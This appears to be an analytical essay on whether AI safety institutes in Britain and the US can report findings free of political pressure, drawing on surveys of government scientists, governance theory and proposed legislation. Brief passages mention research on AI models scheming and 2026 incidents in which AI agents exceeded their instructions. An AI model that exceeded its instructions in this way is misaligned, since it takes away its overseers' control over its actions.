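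An essay like this can also influence what staff believe, because it appeals most to applicants who already share the author's concerns. That effect would not depend on restrictions on speech.

Officials can also speak with a disclaimer. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, an interviewee named Wallich says the gap between what AI can do and how well governments can oversee it is "still widening". The article ends with a note that these are not the official views of UK AISI or the Constellation Institute. Wallich's opinion is milder than much of what Irving said under his official title, so officials don't necessarily save their most alarming opinions for when they speak personally.

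Christopher Summerfield, an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience, became the institute's research director in January 2024. His college, Wadham, gave misinformation and effects on mental health as examples of the risks the institute would study (*Christopher Summerfield is appointed Research Director at the UK AI Safety Institute*, 2024). Irving said in March that Summerfield spent most of his time on AI's effects on society, while Irving himself concentrated on catastrophic risks. Summerfield's best-known contribution to the argument about catastrophe is "Lessons from a Chimp", which criticises the evidence that AI models scheme. The paper is a bad guide to how likely he thinks a catastrophe is, because someone can think the evidence for a danger is poor and still worry about it.

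Reed and Irving, both from the same institute, may have very different views on how much time is left. Irving expects AI companies to make their models good at less clear-cut tasks, such as running a business, by steadily collecting more data. Reed replied that this suggested ten years to him, rather than two or three. However, Reed was interviewing Irving and may have raised an objection he didn't hold.

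### Doubts from colleagues

Colleagues can also make it uncomfortable to express a view about risk. Irving said in March that some people the institute dealt with, inside and outside government, had disputed the idea that humans could lose control of AI. Those in national security usually accepted that the risks existed but had more urgent ones to address. His teams responded by gathering evidence to answer the objections.

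The American institute reportedly had a more bitter dispute in March 2024. VentureBeat, citing anonymous sources, reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to a senior, non-political post at US AISI. Christiano had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models. He also had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good, and to longtermism, which gives priority to humanity's long-term future. Some employees reportedly feared that these ties would compromise the institute's objectivity.

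The story relied on "at least two sources with direct knowledge of the situation", who may not have worked at NIST. VentureBeat didn't name any NIST employee who objected. One source alleged that managers had rushed Christiano through the hiring process. The appointment reportedly came directly from Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary. An Ars Technica article the following month, partly preserved in Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, called the staff opposition "rumors". It also quoted an official defence of Christiano and the institute's other new leaders as "the best in their fields".

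Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, speaking to VentureBeat under his own name, called Christiano "extremely qualified" to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which Biden's executive order had assigned to NIST. But he also understood why scientists used to careful measurement would be apprehensive about a programme to test for "hypothetical risks". The threats to resign are unconfirmed, though the professional disagreement behind them is easy to believe.

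The department appointed Christiano anyway. Although a headline had called him an "AI doomer", he was still at the institute in March 2026, according to Irving, more than a year into Trump's second term and after the institute had changed its name. Collin Burns, by contrast, lost the director's post within days. The White House may have cared much more about who ran the institute than about what its other staff believed.

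If the story is true, the pressure on Christiano came from scientists protecting NIST's reputation, while the president wanted the institute to study catastrophic risks. A new recruit who heard about the threats might have kept similar beliefs quiet without any politician's instruction.

### Former staff of the US institute

An American equivalent of Irving's two interviews is hard to find. When Elizabeth Kelly left as director, she praised her colleagues' technical skill. The two former officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press in November 2026 described reporting lines but didn't say how dangerous they thought AI was.

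Former staff may stay quiet because they know classified results or companies' secrets, want to work in government again, or fear causing trouble for friends who are still there. Their silence is therefore weak evidence that they agreed with either administration.

### Surveys of scientists at US agencies

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that campaigns against political interference in science, ran the largest surveys. In early 2018, just over a year into Trump's first term, it and Iowa State University surveyed 16 agencies. They sent 63,248 invitations and received 4,211 replies, a response rate of 6.67% (Goldman, Carter and colleagues, 2020, *Perceived losses of scientific integrity under the Trump administration*).

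At the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), 83% of scientists surveyed agreed that consideration of political interests made it harder for their agency to base decisions on science. The figures were 58% at three Interior Department agencies, 48% at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), 42% at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and 32% at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). All these scientists worked under the same president, so where they worked made a large difference to their answers.

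The published list of questions includes only one on self-censorship, and it was limited to climate change. Scientists had to say whether they had avoided working on climate change, or using the phrase, "though I was not explicitly told to avoid them". Government Executive's *Federal Scientists Feel Stymied by Censorship, Politicization, and Departures* (2018) included "preemptive self-censorship" among the problems scientists reported. But the question would have missed a drug reviewer who kept quiet about drugs or an AI researcher who stopped writing "safety".

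The group asked a broader question in autumn 2022, under Biden. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Getting Science Back on Track* (2023) covers six agencies, where 1,828 of 46,616 people replied, or 3.92%. Of those who answered:

- 26% said someone had asked or told them to leave politically contentious words out of their scientific work;
- 23% had avoided contentious topics or terms without an explicit instruction;
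- 21% feared repercussions if they used their right to advocacy and self-expression;
- 16% said someone had asked or told them to avoid a contentious topic.

Scientists reported requests to avoid contentious words about as often under Biden as under Trump. Between 2018 and 2022, the share who reported such requests rose from 30% to 36% at the CDC, from 14% to 25% at the FDA and from 16% to 21% at NOAA. It fell at the EPA, the Fish and Wildlife Service and the Department of Agriculture. Scientists were much more positive on other questions. At the EPA, the share who thought political interests hindered science-based decisions fell from 83% to 48%, and the share who thought their office had become more effective over the previous two years rose from 5% to 51%.

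A government can therefore support an agency's mission and still interfere with its wording. The CDC is the best example, because the White House cared a great deal about COVID-19 and what officials said about it. One CDC scientist complained that the Biden White House had kept staff from briefing the press when the agency changed its recommendations. Prime Minister Burnham now cares a great deal about AI, so his advisers might pay more attention to a UK AISI finding that undercut his message than a minister with little interest in AI would have.

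NOAA is the closest comparison with the US institute, because both belong to the Commerce Department. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, NOAA let its scientists talk to journalists without prior approval, but only 34% of NOAA survey respondents said they didn't need approval. The others may not have known the rule, or their managers may have ignored it. Staff at the US institute could likewise be unaware of the Commerce Department's relatively permissive rules on discussing research, or have managers who ignore them.

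### The 2013 survey in Canada

Canada's Conservative government required many scientists to get approval from press officers before giving interviews. The scientists' union, the Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada (PIPSC), hired the polling company Environics to survey its members about such restrictions, and published the results in *The Big Chill* (2013). Environics invited 15,398 members in June 2013 and 4,069 took part. Research Money's *Majority of federal scientists say they are not allowed to speak freely* gives the response rate as 26%.

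In the most famous result, 90% of the scientists rejected the statement that they could speak to the media about their work "freely and without constraints". Anyone who had to clear an interview first should have rejected it, even if the press office always agreed, and by that standard most UK AISI staff would have to reject it too. Most of the scientists didn't want complete freedom either, since 61% thought the government should usually share scientific findings but with some restrictions.

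Other questions are more informative because they are about particular experiences or fears. Of the scientists, 37% said managers or public relations staff had stopped them from answering a question they had the expertise to answer. And 86% didn't believe they could speak publicly without fear of punishment if they knew of a departmental decision that could harm the public.

Another 24% said someone had "often" or "sometimes" asked them to exclude or alter technical information for non-scientific reasons. That figure includes requests from businesses, campaigners and other departments. It was 19% for requests from managers and political staff alone.

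Half the scientists knew of cases in which political interference had compromised health, safety or the environment. Hundreds of people can know about the same case, so this doesn't mean that half had experienced interference themselves. In a reply that Global News printed, the Canadian government defended itself by saying that Canada led the G7 in supporting research at universities and similar institutions. That could be true even if the government's own scientists were no freer to talk.

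| Survey | Invited | Response rate | Self-censorship or fear | Requests to change scientific work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2018 | 63,248 | 6.7% | Asked only about climate change | 14% to 37% at six agencies |
| United States, 2022 | 46,616 | 3.9% | 23% avoided contentious topics or terms | 26% |
| Canada, 2013 | 15,398 | 26% | 86% feared punishment for raising a public danger | 24% often or sometimes |

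### How much the response rates matter

The American percentages describe only the few people who replied. In 2022, 401 scientists said they had censored themselves. The true rate among everyone who received the survey could be anywhere from under 1%, if nobody else had done so, to about 97%, if everyone who didn't reply had. Both extremes are very unlikely, but the survey alone can't show where in that range the rate falls. Goldman and colleagues acknowledge that their 2018 results aren't representative.

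People with a grievance have more reason to spend 20 minutes on a questionnaire about interference, especially one from a group known for opposing it, which would make the figures too high. Consistent with this, the number of EPA scientists who answered a question about their office's effectiveness fell from 449 in 2018 to 294 in 2022, when they were happier.

Fear has the opposite effect. The 2022 invitations went to work email addresses, and the agencies' leaders knew about the survey, so the most frightened scientists may have deleted the message. *How governments influence public health research*, a 2025 literature review, raises the same problem with research that governments commission. Researchers who worry about losing the next contract may not report interference, so published studies would undercount it. Nobody knows whether fear or grievance has the larger effect.

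PIPSC gives a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points for its survey. That figure accounts only for random sampling error, not for differences between the quarter of members who replied and the three-quarters who didn't.

### Surveys since January 2025

The newer surveys mostly cover academics and members of scientific societies. One, which Eric Welch described in The Conversation (republished by QOSHE as *Self‑censorship, more stress, tougher recruiting*, 2026), asked American academic researchers how the second Trump administration's policies had affected them. According to Techdirt's *US Researchers Say Trump’s Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship*, more than two-thirds of respondents had more work-related stress than before January 2025, and about half felt less motivated. The survey also asked whether they had censored themselves since then.

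The Wildlife Society and 13 other organisations sent an anonymous survey to tens of thousands of scientists in fields such as ecology and marine science. The society called the consequences of the new policies "devastating". Its members depend heavily on federal land, data and grants, so they had unusually strong reasons to be upset.

These surveys are useful for judging the general mood in American science, but academics and officials face different threats. A professor who annoys the government may lose only a grant, while an official may lose their job. AI researchers can also find well-paid work at private companies more easily than most ecologists, which should make them less afraid of dismissal.

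### Do officials leave when they disagree?

The US government employed 2,313,216 people in September 2024 and 2,084,618 in January 2026, a fall of 9.9%, according to Eos (2026). These totals don't separate people who resigned in protest from those who retired, took another job or lost their posts in the cuts. Older figures have the same problem. The EPA lost an average of about 219 scientists a year between 2016 and 2020, but the Union of Concerned Scientists attributes such losses partly to early retirement and hiring freezes.

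In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023) matched US federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations to compare officials' politics with the president's. Political appointees left in large numbers when the presidency changed parties, but career officials did not. Most career officials who disagreed with a new president therefore seem to have stayed.

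Officials' work may suffer when the president comes from the other party. Spenkuch, Teso and Xu followed procurement officers, who buy goods and services for the government, through changes of president. Under a president from the other party, the officers' contracts had larger cost overruns, by about 8% of the average overrun. The researchers think lower morale is the likely cause. If evaluators at an AI institute lost motivation in the same way, they might run fewer follow-up tests or put less effort into finding a model's weaknesses. The public would then get a less thorough report and have no way to know why.

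Most of the career officials in that study would have given up job security and pensions by leaving. UK AISI's specialists on two-year contracts have much less to lose, and so do American researchers with offers from AI companies. People who disagree with a new government are therefore probably more likely to leave an AI institute than an ordinary department. If they do, the average opinion among staff will change even if nobody who stays changes their mind.

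### Which agencies resemble the AI institutes?

In 2018, scientists' views of their agency's integrity differed most between the EPA and the FDA. The EPA's scientists worked on climate change and pollution, where their findings conflicted with the president's plans. Several FDA scientists praised their commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, for understanding and defending their work. Goldman and colleagues concluded that leadership has an important influence on how scientists see their agency's integrity.

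By that standard, UK AISI in late 2026 looks more like the FDA, with a sympathetic prime minister and stable leadership. The US institute looks more like the EPA, because it has lost one director after another and has largely stopped publishing test results. But the administration wants some of the work the institute's researchers do, especially on weapons and Chinese models. A cyber-security tester there may feel as comfortable as an FDA scientist did in 2018, while a colleague who would like to study discrimination feels more like a climate scientist at the EPA.

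No one appears to have published a survey of staff at either AI institute, and none of the surveys of US agencies described here included NIST. Such a survey would be difficult to run because British staff couldn't answer it in their official capacity, and the US institute is so small that answers broken down by team and length of service could identify individuals. An outside group might do better to interview former staff and ask which opinions they kept to themselves while working there.

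## Arguments for political control and for legal independence

A democracy may need its officials to keep some of their opinions to themselves. Voters can remove a prime minister or a president, but not a chief scientist. If researchers at an AI institute chose their own priorities and campaigned for their own policies, they would be using public power that nobody elected them to use. But a government that decides which test results the public sees can hide its own mistakes. Political scientists were debating this problem long before AI testing began.

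### Neutral competence

The political scientist Herbert Kaufman argued in 1956 that Americans had wanted three things from public administration: representation, strong executive leadership and "neutral competence". He used the last term to mean expert work that follows objective standards instead of party or personal loyalty. These aims can conflict. Job protection that stops a president from replacing officials with cronies also makes it harder to remove an official who obstructs the president's policies.

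Hugh Heclo's 1975 definition is closer to the position of an AI adviser. As quoted by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, it says that officials give their cooperation and "best independent judgment" to partisan bosses, while staying uncommitted enough to do the same for the next ones. Heclo also called it "loyalty that argues back". A researcher who agrees with every minister in turn doesn't meet this standard, but one can meet it by telling a minister in private that a plan is reckless, then helping to carry it out if overruled.

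### The case for political control

No experiment can show whether £10 million would do more good if spent on testing for bioweapons or on testing for discrimination. Someone has to decide how much each harm matters, and in a democracy that is a job for elected politicians. Even critics of the British government accept this. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by Liam Byrne's committee of MPs, now called the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's AI safeguards but concludes that decisions about acceptable risk must "ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament".

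In Britain this accountability works through ministerial responsibility, the convention that a minister answers to Parliament for everything a department does. In *Artificial intelligence update*, on 7 September 2026, Narayan (2026) gave MPs UK AISI's figures on the growth of cyber skills and described that summer's incidents in which AI agents exceeded their instructions, including one that the institute itself had reported. MPs therefore had a minister to question about the institute's accident. If the institute were fully independent, its head would have to answer instead, and voters couldn't replace that person.

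Neutral officials are also easier for a new government to trust. UK AISI has served Sunak, Starmer and Burnham, and no post on its blog calls for a law. Restraint isn't always enough, though. US AISI's staff didn't campaign against Trump, but he gave the office a new mandate and renamed it twice. It had grown out of an executive order that his party had promised to repeal.

Experts who campaign can lose their access to ministers. In October 2009 Alan Johnson, the Labour home secretary, dismissed David Nutt as chair of the council that advises the government on illegal drugs. Nutt had argued in a published lecture that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than cannabis, LSD and ecstasy, and had criticised the decision to put cannabis in a stricter legal class. Johnson said Nutt "cannot be both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy".

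Johnson was right that ministers decide how the law classifies cannabis. But Nutt's ranking of drugs by harm was a scientific judgement in the council's field. Several other members resigned in protest, so the government also lost advisers it hadn't meant to remove. In 2010 it published principles under which ministers should respect scientific advisers' academic freedom. These cover outside advisers like Nutt but not civil servants, so they wouldn't help a UK AISI evaluator.

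Some scholars think it is too much to expect an elected leader to accept neutrality. Lewis (2005) contrasts Heclo with Terry Moe, who doubted that career staff respond well to a president's direction and thought presidents would look for more responsive people. Rourke describes the suspicion behind this search, which is that officials are biased or even trying to sabotage political leaders' policies. He also observes that neutral competence has appealed most to presidents with modest ambitions for change, which neither Trump nor Burnham has on AI.

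Heclo thought that responsiveness of this kind harmed presidents too. He argued that the Nixon administration's attempts to politicise the White House budget office, now the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), made it less impartial, hampered communication and threatened its institutional memory. The same office had served Roosevelt and Truman expertly and responsively, so a president doesn't always have to choose between expertise and responsiveness. When Trump first proposed Schedule F in 2020, OMB staff feared that replacing people with each administration would destroy the office. One person told Shapiro, "It won't be OMB anymore" (*Threats to Administrative Competence*).

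### The case for publishing what ministers dislike

Voters can hold ministers accountable only if they can tell whether the ministers used their power well, which requires knowing roughly what the ministers knew. If a prime minister approves an AI system for hospitals after reading that its safeguards fail a third of the time, voters can't hold that decision against the prime minister unless they learn the failure rate.

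The case for publication holds whether or not AI is dangerous. Burnham might be as reluctant to publicise evidence that AI's self-improvement had slowed as Trump's officials would be to publicise weak safeguards in an American model.

Silence can also make officials look more united than they are. Suppose ten evaluators privately estimate the chance that AI will escape human control within a decade, and five say 1% while five say 30%. Their institute's report calls the danger "a serious possibility", a phrase all ten can accept. Ministers can then cite the institute's experts whether they want to act or wait, and nobody outside learns how far apart the experts' estimates are.

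The Bank of England shows that an official body can reveal such a split and keep its authority. Nine people on its Monetary Policy Committee vote on interest rates, the minutes record how each voted, and investors have got used to votes of five to four. An AI institute could publish the range of its staff's estimates without naming anyone, though headlines would briefly focus on the highest number.

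Peter Aucoin, a Canadian political scientist, feared that governments would come to want more than silence from officials. He studied Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand in *New Political Governance in Westminster Systems* (2012). Changes in the media, fiercer competition between parties and a more polarised electorate had put all four governments under pressure. Aucoin thought they were responding by campaigning permanently, giving partisan staff more power and taking a personal interest in who got the top jobs in the public service.

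Boston and Halligan explain in *Political Management and New Political Governance* that under these conditions, governments expect officials to "enthusiastically support" their agenda instead of merely carrying it out. Aucoin called this "promiscuous partisanship" because the same officials would have to be just as enthusiastic about the next government's agenda.

*Promiscuously Partisan?*, a later article, challenges him with interviews of senior officials in Australia, Canada and Britain, who consistently stressed the importance of not "crossing the line". The interviews are good evidence that officials still believe in the line, but weaker evidence about their conduct, since an official who had crossed it would be unlikely to tell an interviewer.

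The UK AISI directors' letter to Burnham is a borderline case. It was ordinary advice, but Number 10 published it on the day he called for a world agreement, so two civil servants ended up supplying material for his campaign. If the finding was accurate, they did nothing improper.

### Choosing the subject and changing the result

A common compromise lets politicians decide what officials study but forbids them to change the findings. NIST's scientific integrity order takes roughly this approach, which works well when it is easy to tell a new priority from a falsified result.

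Kyle's February 2025 decision to narrow the institute's remit was permissible by this standard. He announced it openly, and the institute had published so little about bias that there was no embarrassing result to suppress.

The compromise fails when politicians drop a subject because they dislike what researchers have found. In 1993 a study with funding from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) linked keeping a gun at home to a higher risk of homicide there. Gun-rights groups lobbied Congress, which in 1996 barred the CDC from using its injury-prevention money "to advocate or promote gun control" and took away $2.6 million, the amount the agency had spent on gun research the year before. Congress didn't change any data or ban research, but nobody could be sure which studies would count as advocacy, and the CDC largely avoided the subject for more than 20 years.

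Politicians can also mislead people by choosing which accurate results to publish. The US publication halt of June 2026, whose only known exceptions were reports on Chinese models, is an example. CAISI kept testing, so the order was not a decision about what to study.

Decisions about method are harder to classify. CAISI and DeepSeek disagreed about how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the leading American models mainly because they chose different tests. A political appointee who insisted on one set of tests could claim to be setting the agenda, but would also be deciding the result.

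It therefore helps to ask what the politician knew at the time. Cancelling a study before it starts is usually fair, but cancelling it after a briefing on the early results is suspicious. A politician who withholds finished work needs a reason that would apply equally to a welcome result. Politicians can still avoid suspicion by acting on a guess, for example by cancelling tests of American safeguards because they expect bad results. If the institute had already published its work plan, outsiders would at least notice that the tests were missing.

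### Three official bodies under pressure

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which forecasts Britain's economy and public finances, has the compromise written into its founding law, the Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011. The Act forbids the OBR to examine alternatives to government policy, so it can't tell voters what the opposition's tax plans would cost. Within that limit, the OBR has "complete discretion" over how it does its work and a right to the government information it needs. The chancellor needs the consent of a committee of MPs to appoint or dismiss its leading members.

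These protections still let the chancellor control when the OBR published its forecasts. In September 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng, the new chancellor, announced very large tax cuts without a forecast. The OBR had sent him a draft on the day he took office and offered to update it, but he didn't ask it to. The pound fell, the government's borrowing costs rose, and the OBR published its next forecast in November, under his successor. A 2024 law now requires the OBR to assess any very large package of tax and spending measures, even if the chancellor doesn't ask.

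Under the Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007, the UK Statistics Authority answers to Parliament, not to a minister. Its Office for Statistics Regulation checks official figures and publicly criticises people who misuse them. In 2017 the authority's chair, Sir David Norgrove, told Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, that his claim about £350 million a week after Brexit was "a clear misuse of official statistics". Johnson disputed the criticism, and the authority couldn't make him withdraw the claim. In 2020 Norgrove criticised the way the health secretary, Matt Hancock, presented figures on COVID-19 testing. Norgrove kept his job, and publication of the figures continued.

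The authority might write a similar letter to a minister who exaggerated a UK AISI result, since the 2007 Act defines official statistics broadly enough to cover many departmental figures. But independence doesn't make figures accurate. In October 2023 the Office for National Statistics, which the authority oversees, suspended its main employment estimates because too few people were answering the survey.

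The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has weaker legal protection than either British body. It is part of the Labor Department but "largely functions as an independent institution", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Names EJ Antoni to Lead Bureau of Labor Statistics*. Much of that independence is custom. The commissioner has a four-year term, but the president can legally end it early.

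On 1 August 2025 the bureau reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and cut its estimates for May and June by 258,000. Trump ordered the dismissal of the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, that day (Lichtenberg 2025, *Trump orders firing of government labor data chief after jobs report*). The administration accused her of making the revisions to embarrass the president.

The accusation makes little sense given how the bureau works. The American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025) points out that the commissioner has no role in producing the estimates and sees them only shortly before their release. Better Markets' *White House Fires Bureau of Labor Statistics Commissioner* (2025) quotes the Republican senator Cynthia Lummis as saying it was "not the statistician's fault" if accurate numbers disappointed the president.

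Five weeks after the dismissal, under an acting head from its career staff, the bureau still reported weak job figures, with only 22,000 new jobs for August and June's figure revised to a loss. Trump's first choice for commissioner, E.J. Antoni, had no experience in government, and Trump withdrew the nomination after criticism, according to the encyclopedia entry *Erika McEntarfer*. He then nominated Brett Matsumoto, an economist who had joined the bureau in 2015. The Senate confirmed Matsumoto by 51 votes to 47 in August 2026, a year after McEntarfer's dismissal, according to Reuters (Mutikani, 2026).

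The bureau's routines protected its figures even though the law didn't protect McEntarfer. A large career staff produces the figures by published methods, and the bureau releases them on dates announced long in advance, so investors would notice a missing jobs report within minutes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration also belongs to an ordinary department, and ABC News notes that it shares its crash-test data with the public. The US institute had no release calendar and published reports when they were ready, so the public learned of the order to stop from a newspaper.

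An AI institute couldn't copy the monthly jobs report exactly, because AI companies release models at irregular intervals and some results are too dangerous to publish. It could instead promise a public summary within, say, 60 days of each major model's release, and explain any omission. A minister who wanted to suppress a summary would then have to make the institute miss a public deadline.

The dismissal could still influence future statistics in less visible ways. A commissioner whose predecessor lost the job over a revision might hesitate to approve a change of method that would make employment look weaker.

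### Proposals to put UK AISI into law

A law could give the institute powers over companies or, separately, protect it from ministers. Labour's early plan for an AI bill leaned towards protection, since it would have made the institute an "arm's length government body", according to eWeek. Ministers then lost interest. Asked about statutory powers in July 2025, Feryal Clark, a junior minister under Kyle, said existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems. That October, Baroness Lloyd of Effra answered a question about binding regulatory functions by describing the institute's commitment to "rigorous, scientific research". The move to the Cabinet Office took the institute further from arm's-length status by bringing it closer to the prime minister.

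Byrne's committee is mainly interested in powers over companies. The ten gaps it lists include the lack of legal powers to obtain models, require incident reports and halt a dangerous release. The committee warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. None of the ten gaps concerns ministers' control of the institute, so a minister could still withhold a report on a model even if Parliament filled them all.

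In a BBC interview on 6 December 2026, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a law requiring independent tests. He warned that Britain could lose access to overseas technology if it legislated alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could*, quotes him as saying that an AI law was "not something any one country could pass".

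Recent events support his concern about access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relays a Telegraph report that Washington had reversed its request to withhold models from UK AISI. A British statute might not have influenced that decision.

Reynolds's argument is much weaker against a law that only protects the institute from ministers. Such a law could give the institute's head a fixed term, or require the institute to publish its main results, without imposing any duties on American companies. Some companies might share less with the institute if it had to publish, so the law would need to protect trade secrets and dangerous details.

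In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights favours creating a new regulator. The committee, made up of MPs and peers, was most worried about discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get redress. The regulator would have a legal duty to deal with AI discrimination, which Kyle had removed from UK AISI's focus. The chair, Alex Sobel, wants it to "set policy, monitor performance" and enforce the rules, according to the committee's announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). A regulator that set policy would take over some of the decisions that, under the argument for political control, belong to ministers. Parliament could avoid this by limiting the regulator to monitoring and enforcement.

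A body that is legally independent of ministers can still be too close to companies. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds ambitious research, has had unusual freedom from ministers since Parliament created it in 2022. Its chair, Matt Clifford, took a global lobbying job with Anthropic in 2026 and intended to stay on as chair. Chi Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). An independent UK AISI would need its own rules against such conflicts, especially since many of its specialists could work for the companies it tests.

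### American bills after the Supreme Court's ruling

The US Congress can no longer rely on the traditional way to make an agency independent, which is to limit the president's power to dismiss its leaders. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that Trump had lawfully dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, without giving one of the reasons the law required. NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that the ruling overturned a 1935 precedent. If Congress turned the US institute into a commission with fixed terms, a president could probably still dismiss the commissioners. Congress can still require an agency to do specific things by a set date, including publishing its findings.

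*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress that would create a new AI regulator inside the Commerce Department.

| Bill | Who would test models | What it would put into law | What it would leave to politicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, and power for the US institute to limit how fast capabilities grow | The commerce secretary's decision whether to block a model |
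| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval before any advanced model's release | The Commerce Department's decision whether to approve it |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | An evaluation system and power to block dangerous models | Whether there should be any binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act would make the institute far more powerful and harder to abolish. It would also make control of the institute more valuable, because a finding could stop a product worth billions of dollars, and the final decision would belong to a member of the president's Cabinet. The other two bills would have outside organisations do the testing. A White House official couldn't reassign those organisations' staff or order them to report informally to the president's advisers, although the Commerce Department would still decide what to do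 with the test results.

Two Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July 2026, and it included independent audits and compulsory incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte is not a formal backer of the revised bill. A law that only one party supports might protect the institute until the next election, and then give the other party a reason to dismantle it.

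A duty to test models in any of these bills would not by itself require anyone to publish the results. The institute already tested models throughout the summer of 2026, while the public saw almost nothing. A short clause setting a publication deadline would fix this more directly than new powers over companies.

Supporters of these laws often want independence from industry more than from politicians. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports, asked Senate leaders in September for compulsory evaluations that were "substantive, transparent, and independent". Their letter calls for government, not AI companies, to set the safety standards. That would address Heidy Khlaaf's worry about testers who depend on companies' goodwill. The transparency requirement would do more than independence from industry to guard against the White House softening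 a finding.

### A clearinghouse for private auditors

In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh expect neutral oversight by federal agencies to erode, based on the Supreme Court's recent decisions. They would therefore move AI testing to private auditors. A federal clearinghouse would accredit the auditors, collect fees from AI companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each job.

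Neutral assignment of auditors is the most useful part of the plan. A company that picks its own auditor can choose a lenient one, which gives auditors who want repeat business a reason to be lenient. Hashim and colleagues report that Trump's Super Intelligence Force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, so how auditors are chosen will soon matter in practice.

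Private auditors would also be harder to silence than a single government office. They aren't federal employees, so they don't need clearance from the Commerce Department to publish an article or give a speech. An official who wanted to suppress a certain kind of finding would have to pressure several firms. But the auditors' contracts could still require secrecy, so the clearinghouse would have to require publication for the public to benefit.

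Politicians would keep considerable influence, because the federal government would oversee the system and could withdraw accreditation from an auditor whose findings it disliked. After the Slaughter ruling, the president might also be able to dismiss whoever ran the clearinghouse. If the fees remained optional, companies that disliked the results could stop paying. Private firms couldn't easily run tests that require classified knowledge of weapons, so government officials who report to political superiors would still do some of the most sensitive work.
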